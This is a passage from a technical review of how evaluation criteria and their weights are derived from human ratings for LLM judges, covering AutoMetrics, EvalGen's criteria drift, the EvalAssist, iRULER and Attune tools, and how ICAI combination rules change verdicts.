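The last criterion is close to "the traveller can keep to the timetable", from the invented comments earlier. Nothing in the list is specifically about prices. The judge prompt with rated examples may help to predict ratings, but it doesn't name a quality that a developer could improve. This is a bigger problem in a run on HelpSteer2, a set of chatbot answers rated for helpfulness. Two of the five selected candidates were reward models and two were general judge prompts, so only "accuracy and correctness" named a single quality. AutoMetrics selects the candidates that best predict ratings, and these aren't always readable criteria.

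Most of the existing metrics proved unnecessary. Of the 125 candidates selected over 25 runs, 103 were generated, and 20 of the other 22 were reward models.

### Where the weights come from

Ordinary least squares is the obvious way to weight criteria. It finds the weights that predict the ratings with the smallest squared error, and it works when each rating is a sum of points for each criterion. Rao and Callison-Burch used it to recover the unstated point values behind students' exam marks. For three of four questions, the recovered weights explained at least 98.5% of the variation in marks. For the fourth, they explained only 54%, partly because graders had given 13 students full marks for a correct answer without ticking any individual criteria.

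Users' ratings are more like the fourth question, since travellers don't rate plans by adding up points. There are also so few ratings (37 rated plans for 30 candidate criteria) that least squares could fit almost any ratings closely, including random ones. If two candidates measure nearly the same thing, least squares may give one a large positive weight and the other a large negative one.

Ryan and colleagues therefore use partial least squares (PLS) with one component. The program first standardises each candidate's scores, so that they have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. It then looks for the weighted total that varies most closely with the ratings:

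w* = arg max cov(Xw, y)² subject to ‖w‖ = 1

X is the table of standardised scores, with a row for each output and a column for each candidate criterion. y is the list of ratings, and w is the list of weights, so Xw is the weighted total for each output. Fixing the length of w at 1 prevents the program from raising the covariance just by making all the weights bigger.

The solution is simple. Let c₁ be the covariance of the first candidate's scores with the ratings, c₂ that of the second, and so on. The covariance of a weighted total is the weighted total of the covariances:

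cov(Xw, y) = w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + w_d c_d

For a list of weights of fixed length, this sum is largest when the weights are proportional to the covariances (this follows from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality). Each weight is therefore

w_j = c_j / √(c₁² + c₂² + … + c_d²)

Suppose the travel team has three candidate criteria. "States what each item costs" has a covariance of 0.6 with the ratings, "leaves time to spare" has 0.3, and "uses headings" has 0. Each weight is the covariance divided by the square root of 0.36 + 0.09 + 0, which is about 0.67, so the weights are about 0.89, 0.45 and 0. A final regression converts the weighted total to the scale of the ratings without changing the order of the outputs.

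Before the weights are scaled to a length of 1, each depends only on how its candidate criterion varies with the ratings. This makes PLS much steadier than least squares when data are scarce, but duplicates count twice. If the model also proposes "gives a price for every activity", with a covariance of 0.6, the weights become 0.67 for each of the two criteria about prices and 0.33 for spare time. Prices now outweigh spare time by four to one, up from two to one, although the travellers' ratings haven't changed. In the rubric for travel plans, the two criteria about local culture together hold 43% of the weight.

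*Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026) recommends, on theoretical grounds, removing redundant criteria and adjusting the weights of those that remain correlated. If every criterion is at least slightly better than guessing and their errors are mostly unrelated, the upper limit on the chance of a wrong overall verdict falls exponentially as criteria are added. For example, the majority verdict of five criteria that are each right 65% of the time, with independent errors, is right 76% of the time, while five versions of the same criterion are still right only 65% of the time.

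A criterion can also have a small weight even when users care about it. The covariance depends on the judge's scores, so if the judge often gets opening hours wrong, a criterion about them will have a small weight however much they matter to travellers. As with pairwise choices, a quality that never varies gets no weight, but a team may still want to keep "does not recommend closed venues" in case a later version of the assistant starts recommending them.

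Once a team has weights, it should apply them in a calculation and not just list the criteria in a prompt. *JudgeProfile* (2026) fitted weights for 87 attributes to reference labels and kept the six with the largest weights. Recalculating the verdict from those six attributes beat a judge whose prompt listed the same six in a rubric by 1.75 to 2.80 percentage points across three models. The gain is modest, and each set of labels had thousands of training pairs, but the calculation takes almost no compute.

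A team with hardly any ratings can use a model to set the weights. *Not All Criteria Matter* (2026) has a model judge which of two criteria matters more, for every pair, and revise judgments that contradict each other. This improved accuracy on pairwise preferences by up to 5.79% over equal weights. Twenty criteria require 190 comparisons, and the model may lack the knowledge to make them in fields such as medicine. The weights also reflect the model's judgments of what is important, which a team collecting user feedback wants to check.

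### Agreement with people's ratings

Ryan and colleagues tested AutoMetrics on five datasets. SimpEval has ratings of simplified sentences, and HelpSteer2 has ratings of chatbot answers. EvalGen has thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings of product descriptions, collected with a tool that lets people revise criteria as they grade outputs. RealHumanEval records whether programmers accepted suggested code, and CoGym has ratings of travel plans.

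The table shows Kendall's tau, with 95% intervals over five runs. The plain judge received the instructions written for the human raters, where available. In DnA-Eval, a model chooses three criteria and their weights without using ratings.

| Method | SimpEval | HelpSteer2 | EvalGen | RealHumanEval | CoGym |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best existing metric | 0.246 ± 0.00 | 0.327 ± 0.00 | 0.193 ± 0.00 | 0.138 ± 0.00 | 0.074 ± 0.00 |
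| Plain judge, GPT-4o-mini | 0.272 ± 0.02 | 0.259 ± 0.01 | 0.161 ± 0.14 | 0.069 ± 0.01 | 0.199 ± 0.13 |
| DnA-Eval, GPT-4o-mini | 0.234 ± 0.03 | 0.255 ± 0.02 | 0.174 ± 0.16 | 0.152 ± 0.01 | 0.185 ± 0.10 |
| AutoMetrics, GPT-4o-mini | 0.321 ± 0.04 | 0.324 ± 0.01 | 0.334 ± 0.06 | 0.160 ± 0.00 | −0.034 ± 0.17 |
| Plain judge, Qwen3-32B | 0.294 ± 0.04 | 0.334 ± 0.02 | 0.272 ± 0.13 | 0.025 ± 0.01 | 0.276 ± 0.19 |
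| DnA-Eval, Qwen3-32B | 0.042 ± 0.04 | 0.260 ± 0.02 | 0.232 ± 0.19 | 0.071 ± 0.15 | 0.353 ± 0.25 |
| AutoMetrics, Qwen3-32B | 0.316 ± 0.02 | 0.342 ± 0.01 | 0.382 ± 0.05 | 0.145 ± 0.00 | 0.365 ± 0.08 |

Kendall's tau measures how well two rankings agree. Take every possible pair of outputs and check whether the metric and the person put them in the same order. Tau is the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order, so 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what guessing would achieve. A tau of 0.3 means that 65% of the pairs are in the same order and 35% are reversed. (Ties complicate this. With equal numbers of thumbs up and down, and the usual correction for ties, a tau of 0.3 would mean that an output with a thumbs up outscores one with a thumbs down about 71% of the time.)

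Correlations of this size are useful for comparing two versions of a system over hundreds of outputs, where many of the errors cancel out, but they are too low for deciding whether a single itinerary is good enough to send.

AutoMetrics beat the plain judge in nine of the ten comparisons. The exception was travel planning with GPT-4o-mini, where it did no better than guessing. The largest consistent gains were on EvalGen and RealHumanEval, where the plain judge also had the least detailed instructions. On EvalGen, the whole instruction was "Is this response good (1) or bad (0)?" The SimpEval and HelpSteer2 instructions described several levels of quality, and there AutoMetrics gained only 0.01 to 0.07. Part of its advantage may therefore come from giving the judge any criteria at all. But DnA-Eval also gives the judge criteria, and AutoMetrics had the higher average in nine of ten comparisons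 with it, so the ratings probably contributed too.

The intervals are too narrow for a team that wants to predict how the method will do on its own data. The best existing metric has an interval of zero on every dataset, which suggests that all five runs used the same test outputs. If so, the intervals show how much the results vary between runs of AutoMetrics, but not how much they would vary with other outputs. EvalGen has 100 rated outputs, and 57 were used for training, which left at most 43 for testing. With so few, chance alone can move tau by about 0.2 in either direction, which is more than the difference between AutoMetrics (0.382) and the plain judge (0.272).

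RealHumanEval has 5,204 outputs, so its results are much more certain, but they are also low, with no method scoring above 0.16. A programmer might reject good code because she was about to write something else, or accept poor code because it is quick to fix. If so, behaviour would be a noisy guide to quality even with plenty of data.

Combining several criteria was mainly useful for limiting the harm when the one that looked best was the wrong choice, which happens often with few ratings. In tests on separate development data, the single top candidate did as well as five on HelpSteer2 (0.393 and 0.387). On EvalGen, one candidate averaged 0.353 with an interval of ±0.23, while five averaged 0.474 with ±0.03.

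### Sensitivity, score stability and the number of ratings

Ryan and colleagues also tested whether the scores change when quality changes and stay stable otherwise. They used a language model to worsen some outputs from SimpEval, HelpSteer2 and CoGym and to rewrite others without lowering their quality, for example by changing the order or using synonyms.

Sensitivity is the share of worse versions that get a lower score than the original. It ranged from 81.0% to 97.8%, depending on the dataset, compared with 50% for guessing. Score stability is 1 minus the average change in score, on a scale from 0 to 1, when the quality stays the same. If rewording an itinerary moves its score from 0.70 to 0.64, its stability is 0.94. AutoMetrics was more stable than a random baseline on all three datasets, but Ryan and colleagues give the values only in a chart. Both measures are needed because a metric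 that gave every output the same score would be perfectly stable but have no sensitivity.

As a check, a colleague who was not involved in the project rated 150 of the SimpEval sentences. Their ratings gave a sensitivity of 0.83 and a stability of 0.80, which suggests that the altered sentences mostly had the intended effect. The colleague didn't find about a sixth of the supposedly worse sentences to be worse, so a metric shouldn't be expected to reach 100%.

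Detecting deliberate damage is easier than predicting which of two ordinary outputs a person will rate higher. This explains how AutoMetrics can have a sensitivity above 80% and a tau around 0.3. A team can use high sensitivity as evidence that the rubric will catch a release that makes the assistant clearly worse, but not as evidence that it captures users' tastes.

To find out how many ratings AutoMetrics needs, Ryan and colleagues ran it with 5 to 160 training examples on SimpEval and up to 640 on HelpSteer2 and RealHumanEval. Performance levelled off at about 80 examples. With fewer, the weights varied a lot from run to run.

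Eighty ratings is a good target for a first attempt, but the levelling-off doesn't mean that 80 are enough to learn what users want. More ratings make the weights more precise, but they can't help if none of the candidates measures what users care about. The test also left out EvalGen and CoGym, the datasets most like a new product with few users, because they were too small.

If the team later changes the judge model, it should run the whole method again. Ryan and colleagues found that criteria produced with one model worked less well when another model applied them.

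### Many candidates and few ratings

The more candidate criteria a team tests, the more likely it is that a worthless one will look good by chance. At the usual 5% significance level, a criterion unrelated to the ratings has a 5% chance of passing. If a team tests 20 such criteria and they are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. With 30 criteria, it is about 79%.

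Real candidate criteria overlap, which lowers these figures somewhat. But when one worthless criterion passes, its near-duplicates are also likely to pass, and the team may take their agreement as confirmation.

AutoMetrics keeps the five candidates with the largest weights and doesn't require each to pass a significance test, so it would select five even if all 30 were worthless. With 80 ratings, the best of 30 independent, worthless candidates would typically have a correlation of about 0.25 with the ratings. With 37 ratings, as in CoGym, it would be about 0.37. (These are Pearson correlations, which tend to be larger than Kendall's tau for the same data.) The rule against negative weights would remove only about half of the worthless candidates, because their weights are as likely to be positive as negative.

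The results are consistent with this reasoning. On CoGym, AutoMetrics scored 0.433 on the development data with only generated candidates and 0.329 when it could also choose from the bank of existing metrics. On HelpSteer2, which has many more ratings and suits some of the existing metrics, adding the bank raised the score from 0.308 to 0.387. Ryan and colleagues therefore leave the bank out by default when a team has fewer than 80 ratings.

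The easiest remedy is to test fewer candidates. With five worthless candidates, the chance of at least one false success is 23%. A team can shorten the list before looking at the ratings by merging duplicates and removing candidates that make no sense as goals.

Another remedy is a stricter test, such as the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of candidates. With 20 candidates, each has to pass at 0.25% instead of 5%. With 80 ratings, this raises the correlation needed from about 0.22 to 0.33. The stricter test also rejects more good criteria. A criterion with a true correlation of 0.3 would pass the ordinary test about three times in four, but the stricter one only a little more than one time in three. Other corrections reject fewer good criteria because they allow a small share of the selected ones to be false, which may suit a team that plans to review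 the list anyway.

Held-out ratings give the most direct check, but the travel team's 16 held-out itineraries are too few to test single criteria usefully, since only correlations of about 0.5 or more would be significant. The team could instead use cross-validation, dividing the itineraries into five groups and holding out each in turn. It would have to repeat the whole procedure each time, including generating the candidates. The model's prompt shows which outputs had high and low ratings, so a candidate can be fitted to the sample before the regression starts.

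Collecting more outputs from the same few requests helps less than one might expect. When Ryan and colleagues used AutoMetrics to improve an airline assistant, their 200 records covered only 25 different tasks, and they warn that criteria derived from such data can reflect the quirks of those tasks.

AutoMetrics adds a warning to its report when the correlation between the selected criteria and the ratings isn't significant at the 5% level. The warning is useful, but if a team tests significance on the same ratings it used to select the criteria, the correlation will look more significant than it is.

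Ryan and colleagues also recommend that someone who knows the field review the criteria. A reviewer can quickly delete details that are too specific, such as those in the rubric for travel plans. Its most heavily weighted criterion is supposed to apply to any destination, but the description of a top score mentions snow monkeys, winter illuminations in Sapporo and eating at KFC for Christmas. These details fit a winter trip to Japan, and a judge could mark down a good plan for Hong Kong because of them.

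A criterion can also pass every statistical test and still not belong in the rubric, as with the votes against refusals on Chatbot Arena. One of EvalGen's criteria for product descriptions is "avoidance of weaknesses", which favours descriptions that leave out drawbacks such as "may clog pores". The graders may have preferred those descriptions, but the company may not want to hide these drawbacks from its customers.

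## Letting users revise the criteria while they grade

In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) found that people often change their standards as they grade outputs. They built EvalGen, a tool in which users edit criteria and grade outputs in the same session, and observed how each activity affected the other. The methods described so far assume that a person's standards stay the same, because they treat feedback as fixed and look for criteria that fit it.

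### How EvalGen works

EvalGen starts from a prompt and a set of outputs that a model has produced with it.

1. GPT-4 reads the prompt and suggests criteria that an output can pass or fail, such as a maximum length.
2. The user edits, adds or deletes criteria, and chooses for each one whether code or an LLM judge should check it.
3. GPT-4 writes several candidate checks for each criterion, as Python functions or judge prompts. EvalGen runs every candidate on all the outputs.
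4. In the meantime, the user gives outputs a thumbs up or down. EvalGen alternates between outputs that probably have faults, going by the checks they fail, and outputs that probably don't.
5. For each criterion, EvalGen keeps the candidate check that agrees best with the grades, as long as it doesn't fail too many good outputs.
6. A report card shows how well the chosen checks agree with the grades.

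Users can also write their own criteria from the start, or grade at least five outputs before they see any suggestions.

EvalGen uses two measures of agreement. The catch rate is the share of bad outputs that fail at least one check. (Shankar and colleagues call it coverage, but it differs from AutoLibra's feedback coverage.) The false failure rate is the share of good outputs that fail at least one check. Suppose a developer grades 20 itineraries, and 10 are good and 10 bad. If 6 of the bad ones and 1 of the good ones fail a check, the catch rate C is 60% and the false failure rate F is 10%. EvalGen combines the two in a harmonic mean:

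alignment = 2 × C × (1 − F) / (C + (1 − F))

In the example, this gives 2 × 0.6 × 0.9 / 1.5 = 0.72. A check that failed every output would catch all the bad ones but score 0.

An output fails if it fails any check, so adding checks can raise the false failure rate as well as the catch rate. Four checks that each wrongly fail 10% of good outputs would together fail 34% of them if their errors were independent. The report card also likely overstates how well the checks agree with the user's grades, because EvalGen used those same grades to choose the checks.

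Shankar and colleagues compared EvalGen with SPADE, an earlier tool that generates both criteria and checks without asking the user about them. The two tasks were extracting facts from doctor-patient conversations and writing product descriptions.

| | Medical facts, EvalGen | Medical facts, SPADE | Product descriptions, EvalGen | Product descriptions, SPADE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checks | 3 | 5 | 4 | 9 |
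| Catch rate | 33% | 33% | 73% | 49% |
| False failure rate | 10% | 10% | 39% | 39% |

EvalGen did at least as well as SPADE with fewer checks, although it had only 16 graded outputs per task and SPADE had all of them. But the research team wrote EvalGen's criteria, and two of its members had graded every output, so the team knew the data far better than a new user would. The checks were also not good enough to use unattended. On the product descriptions, they caught about 36 of the 49 bad outputs and wrongly failed about 20 of the 51 good ones, so more than a third of the descriptions they flagged were fine.

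### Criteria drift

Nine people who build products with language models then tried EvalGen for up to 40 minutes each. In their task, a model had to pick out up to three well-known people or other entities from each of 100 tweets and describe each one in a sentence, without extracting hashtags.

Eight of the nine participants were pleased with the criteria that GPT-4 suggested, but they were less happy with the finished checks. On a scale from 1 to 7, their agreement that the checks matched their grades ranged from 1 to 6 and averaged 3.8. Shankar and colleagues think this was mainly because participants were still unsure of their own criteria. Participants needed criteria to grade the outputs, but grading changed the criteria, which the researchers call criteria drift.

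Five participants wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of bad output, and the same five also reinterpreted existing ones. Two of them had a criterion that the extracted entities should be proper nouns. At first they gave a thumbs down to any output with an entity that wasn't a proper noun. After seeing how much the outputs varied, they decided it was enough for most of the entities to be proper nouns.

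Hashtags caused more trouble because some outputs repeated a hashtag such as #Nike, while others dropped the symbol and listed Nike as an entity. One participant hadn't considered whether the second version was acceptable, and said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it." Of two others, one didn't want Nike in the output at all if it came from a hashtag, and the other only wanted the symbol removed. EvalGen gave both the same check, which looked for the # character. The check matched the second person's grades but not the first's, and more grading wouldn't have helped, because every candidate check was based on the same misreading of the criterion.

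Several participants went back and changed earlier grades. The two who graded first found it useful but still refined their criteria afterwards. Another participant twice gave a thumbs down to an output they didn't consider bad, to be consistent with earlier grades.

Grades given under an old rule can make a good check look bad. Suppose a user grades ten outputs by the rule that every entity must be a proper noun, and fails four. She then relaxes the rule to require only that most entities be proper nouns. Three of the four failed outputs would pass the new rule. She fails two of the next ten outputs, so her records now contain six bad outputs. A check that applied her new rule perfectly would fail only three of them, giving it a catch rate of 50%. Such drift is also a problem for methods like AutoMetrics, which would try to fit one set of weights to ratings that follow two standards.

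Shankar and colleagues doubt that criteria would settle if people graded for longer, because new outputs would keep prompting changes. They compare this to teachers adjusting a marking scheme as they see more students' work. This is plausible, but 40-minute sessions are too short to show whether the changes would become rarer after a few hundred outputs.

### Discovering values or fitting the outputs

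People may discover what they value only when they see an output that meets or violates it. But they may also fit their criteria too closely to the particular outputs they see. If the product later switches to a new model, those criteria are less likely to still work than criteria that express what people value.

The EvalGen study shows signs of users both discovering criteria and fitting them to the model's outputs. One of the participants who graded first found rules that weren't in the prompt, which seems like discovery. Relaxing a criterion from "all" to "most" looks more like fitting, and Shankar and colleagues say that participants reinterpreted criteria to suit the model's behaviour. If a later model extracted only proper nouns, the relaxed criterion would be needlessly lenient.

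Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, raise the question of overfitting. They recruited five dietitians, five maths teachers and ten lay users who had received help from a dietitian or a maths tutor. Each person worked on three requests, such as recommending a breakfast or giving a pupil a hint. They first read only the request and spent about ten minutes writing criteria for a good answer. They then read three answers from different models and spent about 15 minutes adding and refining criteria. Five language models went through the same two stages.

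Before seeing any answers, the experts based their criteria on professional knowledge. One dietitian wanted cereals with less than 20% of the recommended daily limit for added sugar. Lay users cared more about plain language and layout, and the models' criteria mostly restated the request.

Experts seem to have discovered some of their later criteria by reading the outputs. When an answer recommended the paleo diet and carb cycling for weight loss, a dietitian added a criterion to exclude both. She presumably already objected to these diets but hadn't thought to rule them out. The language models, by contrast, didn't add criteria for things that were missing or wrong.

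Other criteria followed the answers closely. After one answer opened by calling a product a poor choice, a dietitian required answers to say right away whether a product was ideal. Experts, lay users and models all added criteria for features they had just seen, so their lists became more alike. The dietitians had written no criteria about how easy an answer was to understand, but added an average of 4.2 each after reading the answers. This fits both explanations, since the answers could have reminded them of something they had always valued.

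Some topics also became rarer in the second stage. Before seeing the answers, dietitians wrote an average of 2.6 criteria about asking follow-up questions, compared with 0.6 afterwards. Szymanski and colleagues suggest that concrete outputs may have narrowed people's attention. However, the second figure includes only criteria that people added or refined, and they had little reason to repeat those they had already written.

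The study can't show whether grading helped people discover their criteria or led them to fit their criteria to the answers they saw, because everyone in a field saw the same answers and nobody revised their criteria without seeing any. A better experiment would randomly assign people to three groups. Two groups would each grade outputs from a different model, and the third would spend the same time rethinking its criteria without seeing outputs. If the third group changed its criteria as much as the others, the changes would be due to extra thought, not the outputs.

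The first two groups might write different criteria only because they came across different faults, so a difference wouldn't prove that people had fitted their criteria to the outputs. To find out, the researchers would have to show each group the other's new criteria. If people had discovered something they valued, the other group should often accept it, but criteria that merely described one model's habits should be less convincing to people who hadn't seen its outputs.

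An even more direct test would be whether the revised criteria predict new grades better than the original ones do. Participants would grade fresh outputs, some from the model they had already seen and some from another, without looking at their criteria. If the revised criteria predicted grades better for both models, the revision would have captured something general. If they did so only for the familiar model, they would be fitted to that model. Neither study included such a test.

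### What later tools add

Three newer tools give users more ways to revise criteria. *EvalAssist* (Ashktorab, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) lets users reword a criterion and rerun an LLM judge until they are satisfied. *iRULER* (Bai, Muller and colleagues, 2026) adds feedback on the rubric itself. Attune, the tool in *Who's Keeping Score?* (Chopra, Shankar and colleagues, 2026), derives criteria and scoring rules from comparisons between pairs of texts and lets users correct the result.

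| Tool | Participants | What the user studies measured |
|---|---|---|
| EvalAssist | 15 practitioners at IBM, with six tasks each | Changes to criteria, number of evaluations, agreement with the judge, trust, mental effort and preferences |
| iRULER | 48 people revising essays, 36 designing rubrics, and 6 doing both | Quality according to an LLM judge, time and number of revisions, perceived helpfulness and confidence |
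| Attune | 8 experts in healthcare, law, education and AI evaluation | How they corrected scores, and their ratings of quality and control |

These user studies show how people revise their criteria and what can go wrong, but none tested whether the revised criteria could predict a user's grades on new outputs.

The 15 EvalAssist participants ran 131 evaluations in 90 tasks, so they usually stopped after one or two. They ran more when the judge assessed each output separately than when it compared outputs in pairs. In the separate assessments, the most common change (37%) was to make a criterion more specific. Many criteria became so specific that they suited only the example the user was working on. One criterion for a good summary required it to describe a dress worn by Vivien Leigh, with the price and date. That may be a good test for summaries of one article about an auction, but it is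 useless for other articles. This is the clearest sign in any of the studies that users fit criteria to particular examples, and Ashktorab and colleagues recommend showing users a range of examples to prevent it.

Some participants also changed their expected verdict after reading the judge's explanation. One wrote, "The AI judge was more accurate than me on my own faithfulness metric." That participant may well have been right, but when users change their verdicts to match the judge's, agreement rises even if neither the criterion nor the judge has improved. High agreement therefore means little unless users settled on their grades before seeing the judge's.

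In iRULER, users write a rubric themselves instead of deriving it from feedback. An LLM judge then uses a "rubric-of-rubrics" to assess whether the criteria suit the task, the levels are distinct and the descriptions are clear. Users can ask why the rubric received a score, why it didn't receive a higher one, and how to improve it. Rubrics designed with iRULER scored an average of 86.3 out of 100, compared with 79.7 for rubrics by people who saw the scores without explanations and 78.4 for rubrics by people who received only general comments.

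These scores came from the same rubric-of-rubrics that iRULER's users had been trying to satisfy, although scores from a judge that didn't use it showed a similar gap. Users could replace their rubric with a model's improved version in one click, so part of the gain may come from the model rather than the users. Two writing tutors checked the judge's scores for essays, but no expert checked its scores for rubrics. The experiment shows that iRULER helps people write rubrics that look well made, but not that those rubrics express what they value.

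Six other people each wrote a rubric, applied it to a text and then revised both, over an average of 1.9 further rounds. One noticed that her criterion for organisation was also picking up grammar, and narrowed it. Another said that using a rubric straight after writing it exposed its flaws, but that thinking about the rubric and the essay at once was overwhelming. The average score for the texts rose by 10.5 points between the first and last rounds, though some of the increase could have come from easier criteria, since the rubrics had also changed.

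Attune is closer to the methods in the earlier sections. GPT-4.1 compares a sample of pairs and gives reasons for each verdict, and Attune merges the reasons into criteria. An optimisation program then assigns scores that contradict as few of the comparisons as possible. Attune then combines the criteria that are especially common at each score into rules. In a test on emergency patients, for example, a rule might assign a certain severity to patients with slow capillary refill and an altered mental state. If a user moves a patient to another score or edits a rule, the program recalculates all the scores while keeping that correction.

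Chopra and colleagues tested this with simulated corrections on data that experts had already scored. On 86 emergency patients, Attune matched the experts' exact scores 60% of the time before any corrections, compared with 36% for an ordinary prompt. One correct example for each score raised Attune's match rate only to 63%, while written rules raised it to 86%. Rules also helped more than examples on the other two datasets. But the rules came from guidelines supplied with each dataset, which users who are still working out their criteria don't have.

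The eight experts who used Attune checked its criteria early and rarely returned to them. In this first check, an emergency surgeon added age because blood loss is more dangerous for children. Most later changes concerned scores and the rules for combining criteria. Sessions lasted only about an hour and the experts worked with a single set of texts, so this pattern may not mean that criteria settle quickly. The experts may also have trusted Attune's list too readily. Some added a criterion, saw that no text met it, and took this as a sign that the original list was complete. It could equally mean that every text lacked something they wanted, just as the travel assistant's itineraries never leave an afternoon free.

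### When to grade, regrade and stop

Whether to ask for criteria or grades first depends on who is answering. Szymanski and colleagues recommend that experts write criteria before they see any outputs, so that the outputs can't narrow their standards, and review the outputs afterwards if there is time. For lay users, they recommend collecting criteria while the users try the product. Nobody has tested this workflow, but it is consistent with what the two groups did in their study. For the travel assistant, a travel agent could first write down requirements such as realistic transfer times, while travellers could begin by grading. One EvalGen participant thought everyone should look at 20 outputs first, which seems reasonable for people who have no criteria yet.

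The outputs should cover many different requests and, if possible, more than one model. Graders should record their own verdict before they see the judge's. It also helps to ask for a grade on each criterion, as four of the nine EvalGen participants wanted, because a thumbs down on a whole output doesn't show which criterion the output failed.

A change to the criteria can make old grades wrong, but often in only one direction. If an output has to pass every criterion, adding a criterion or making one stricter can only turn a thumbs up into a thumbs down, so the team needs to recheck only the outputs with a thumbs up. When a criterion is loosened, only those with a thumbs down need rechecking. If a criterion changes its meaning, as "no hashtags" did, the team should recheck every output it applies to. Graders shouldn't see their old grades, since they may repeat them to be consistent. Including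 a few outputs that the change can't affect will show how much grades vary without it.

A team should number each version of the rubric and record that number with every grade and score. Attune saves a snapshot after each change and shows which scores changed. The team should also record the judge's model and instructions, because other models, and even repeated runs of the same model, can apply the same wording differently. For each change to the rubric, the team should note the reason and the output that prompted it. If the reason is that the assistant rarely meets the criterion, someone other than the grader should approve the change. To compare two releases of the assistant, the team has to score both with the same version of the rubric. If 70% of one release's itineraries pass under version 3 and 80% of the next release's pass under version 4, the increase may be due entirely to the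 change in the rubric.

EvalAssist's participants stopped when they felt satisfied, and some of EvalGen's stopped because they were tired. A better rule is to stop when a large enough batch of fresh outputs leads to no further changes to the criteria. A batch of 20 can rule out only frequent changes, because if one output in seven would still prompt a change, there is about a 5% chance that none of the 20 would. With a batch of 60, the chance is about the same if one output in 20 would prompt a change.

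After that, the team can freeze the rubric and measure its catch rate and false failure rate on outputs that nobody used while revising it. A new model, prompt or group of users is a reason to start grading again, just as AutoLibra adds metrics when agents change and new comments come in.

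## Testing whether the same feedback yields the same criteria and verdicts

Even when people's standards don't drift, a method can produce a different rubric from the same feedback each time it runs. The travel team could derive criteria from its 65 pairs of itineraries twice and get the rule about prices only the first time. Or both runs could produce that rule in the same words, but it could favour different itineraries when applied.

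Four things can vary while the feedback stays the same. To test one of them, a team has to keep the others fixed.

| What can vary | What the team changes | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| The criteria proposed | The random seed, which fixes a program's random choices | How many criteria return, judging by their verdicts on the same pairs |
| The verdict on each criterion | Nothing, since the same judge applies the same criteria again | The share of verdicts that stay the same |
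| The combination rule | The rule, applied to the same verdicts | The share of overall verdicts that stay the same |
| The model doing each job | One model, in one job | The change in criteria or verdicts, compared with the change between runs of a single model |

The score stability that Ryan and colleagues measured for AutoMetrics is a separate matter, because they changed the outputs and kept the metric.

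### Discoverer, annotator and executor

Clifford and colleagues divide methods like ICAI into three parts. A discoverer proposes criteria from people's choices. An annotator applies each criterion to each pair and votes for answer A, answer B or "not applicable". An executor turns the criteria into an overall verdict. In ICAI, the executor is an LLM judge that receives the principles and both answers but not the annotator's votes.

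Clifford and colleagues ran ICAI on AlpacaEval, Chatbot Arena and PRISM with six models, for a total of 18 configurations. For each configuration, a program built a list of 30 principles from 520 or 800 training pairs by repeatedly adding the principle that most improved a majority vote. They then compared five executors, or methods of reaching a verdict from the principles, on 128 or 400 held-out pairs. One was the usual LLM judge. The other four used the annotator's votes: a majority vote, a priority rule that follows the most accurate principle that applies, a decision tree, and LightGBM, which combines many small trees.

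They also tested ICAI+, which changes how principles get onto the list. The annotator tries each candidate principle on up to 100 training pairs. The program discards a candidate that applies to very few pairs (under 2% or 4%, depending on the configuration) or is right less than about 55% of the time. If a candidate's accuracy is only slightly higher, usually below 65%, the discoverer rewrites it using examples of where it succeeded and failed. The new version goes through the same test. Rewritten principles often contain exceptions, such as "except when the prompt requests brevity or a simplified format".

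### How a combination rule can decide the outcome

Suppose three criteria apply to two itineraries, A and B. "States what each item costs" favours itinerary A and has been right 70% of the time. "Leaves time to spare" and "uses clear headings" favour itinerary B, and each has been right 60% of the time.

- A priority rule follows the most accurate criterion and picks A.
- A majority vote picks B by two to one.
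- A weighted vote can give each criterion its log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is its accuracy. The criterion for A gets ln(0.7 / 0.3), or 0.85. Those for B get ln(0.6 / 0.4), or 0.405 each, which makes 0.81. A wins by 0.85 to 0.81.

Log-odds are the best weights if the criteria make their errors independently, but here they barely favour A. If the errors are independent and A and B were equally likely to win beforehand, the probability that the traveller prefers A is 0.7 × 0.4 × 0.4 / (0.7 × 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.6 × 0.6), or 51%. The accuracies are only estimates. In the earlier example, the rule about prices was right on 14 of 20 pairs. If it had been right on 13, its weight would have been 0.62, and B would have won.

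A rubric that lists these three criteria without a combination rule therefore doesn't determine which itinerary is better. An LLM judge will still pick one, but the team won't know how it resolved the conflict.

### How often the executor changes the verdict

The table shows Clifford and colleagues' averages over the 18 configurations. Reconstruction accuracy is the share of held-out human choices that an executor reproduced.

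| Executor | Accuracy, ICAI | Accuracy, ICAI+ | Agreement with LLM judge, ICAI | Agreement with LLM judge, ICAI+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM judge | 64.5% | 65.5% | | |
| Majority vote | 60.7% | 64.6% | 73.4% | 78.4% |
| Priority rule | 60.1% | 62.5% | 71.0% | 75.2% |
| LightGBM | 61.3% | 64.6% | 72.8% | 76.5% |
| Decision tree | 58.0% | 62.3% | 67.3% | 74.8% |

With ICAI's principles, the LLM judge and the majority vote agreed on 73.4% of pairs. Clifford and colleagues had balanced the labels by swapping the order of the answers, so the two would agree on 50% of pairs by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is (0.734 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5), or about 0.47. With ICAI+, kappa rises to about 0.57.

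The combination rule accounts for only part of this disagreement, because the LLM judge also reads the answers itself. The judge sees the user's prompt too, while the annotator sees only the two answers and the principles. The annotator therefore can't properly apply an exception for prompts that request brevity.

The majority vote and the priority rule give a cleaner comparison because they use identical votes. They gave the same verdict on 83.4% of pairs with ICAI and 85.7% with ICAI+. By this measure, changing only the combination rule changes about one overall verdict in six or seven.

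Average accuracy doesn't show how often two rules for combining verdicts disagree. With ICAI, the majority vote and the priority rule had almost the same accuracy (60.7% and 60.1%) but disagreed on about 17% of pairs. In *From Structure to Validity*, Qian, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried four weighting schemes while keeping the criteria and verdicts fixed. Accuracy stayed between 71.3% and 73.3% with two judge models, and they conclude that elaborate weighting adds little. But a team that wants to explain why a particular itinerary lost still needs to know which rule was used.

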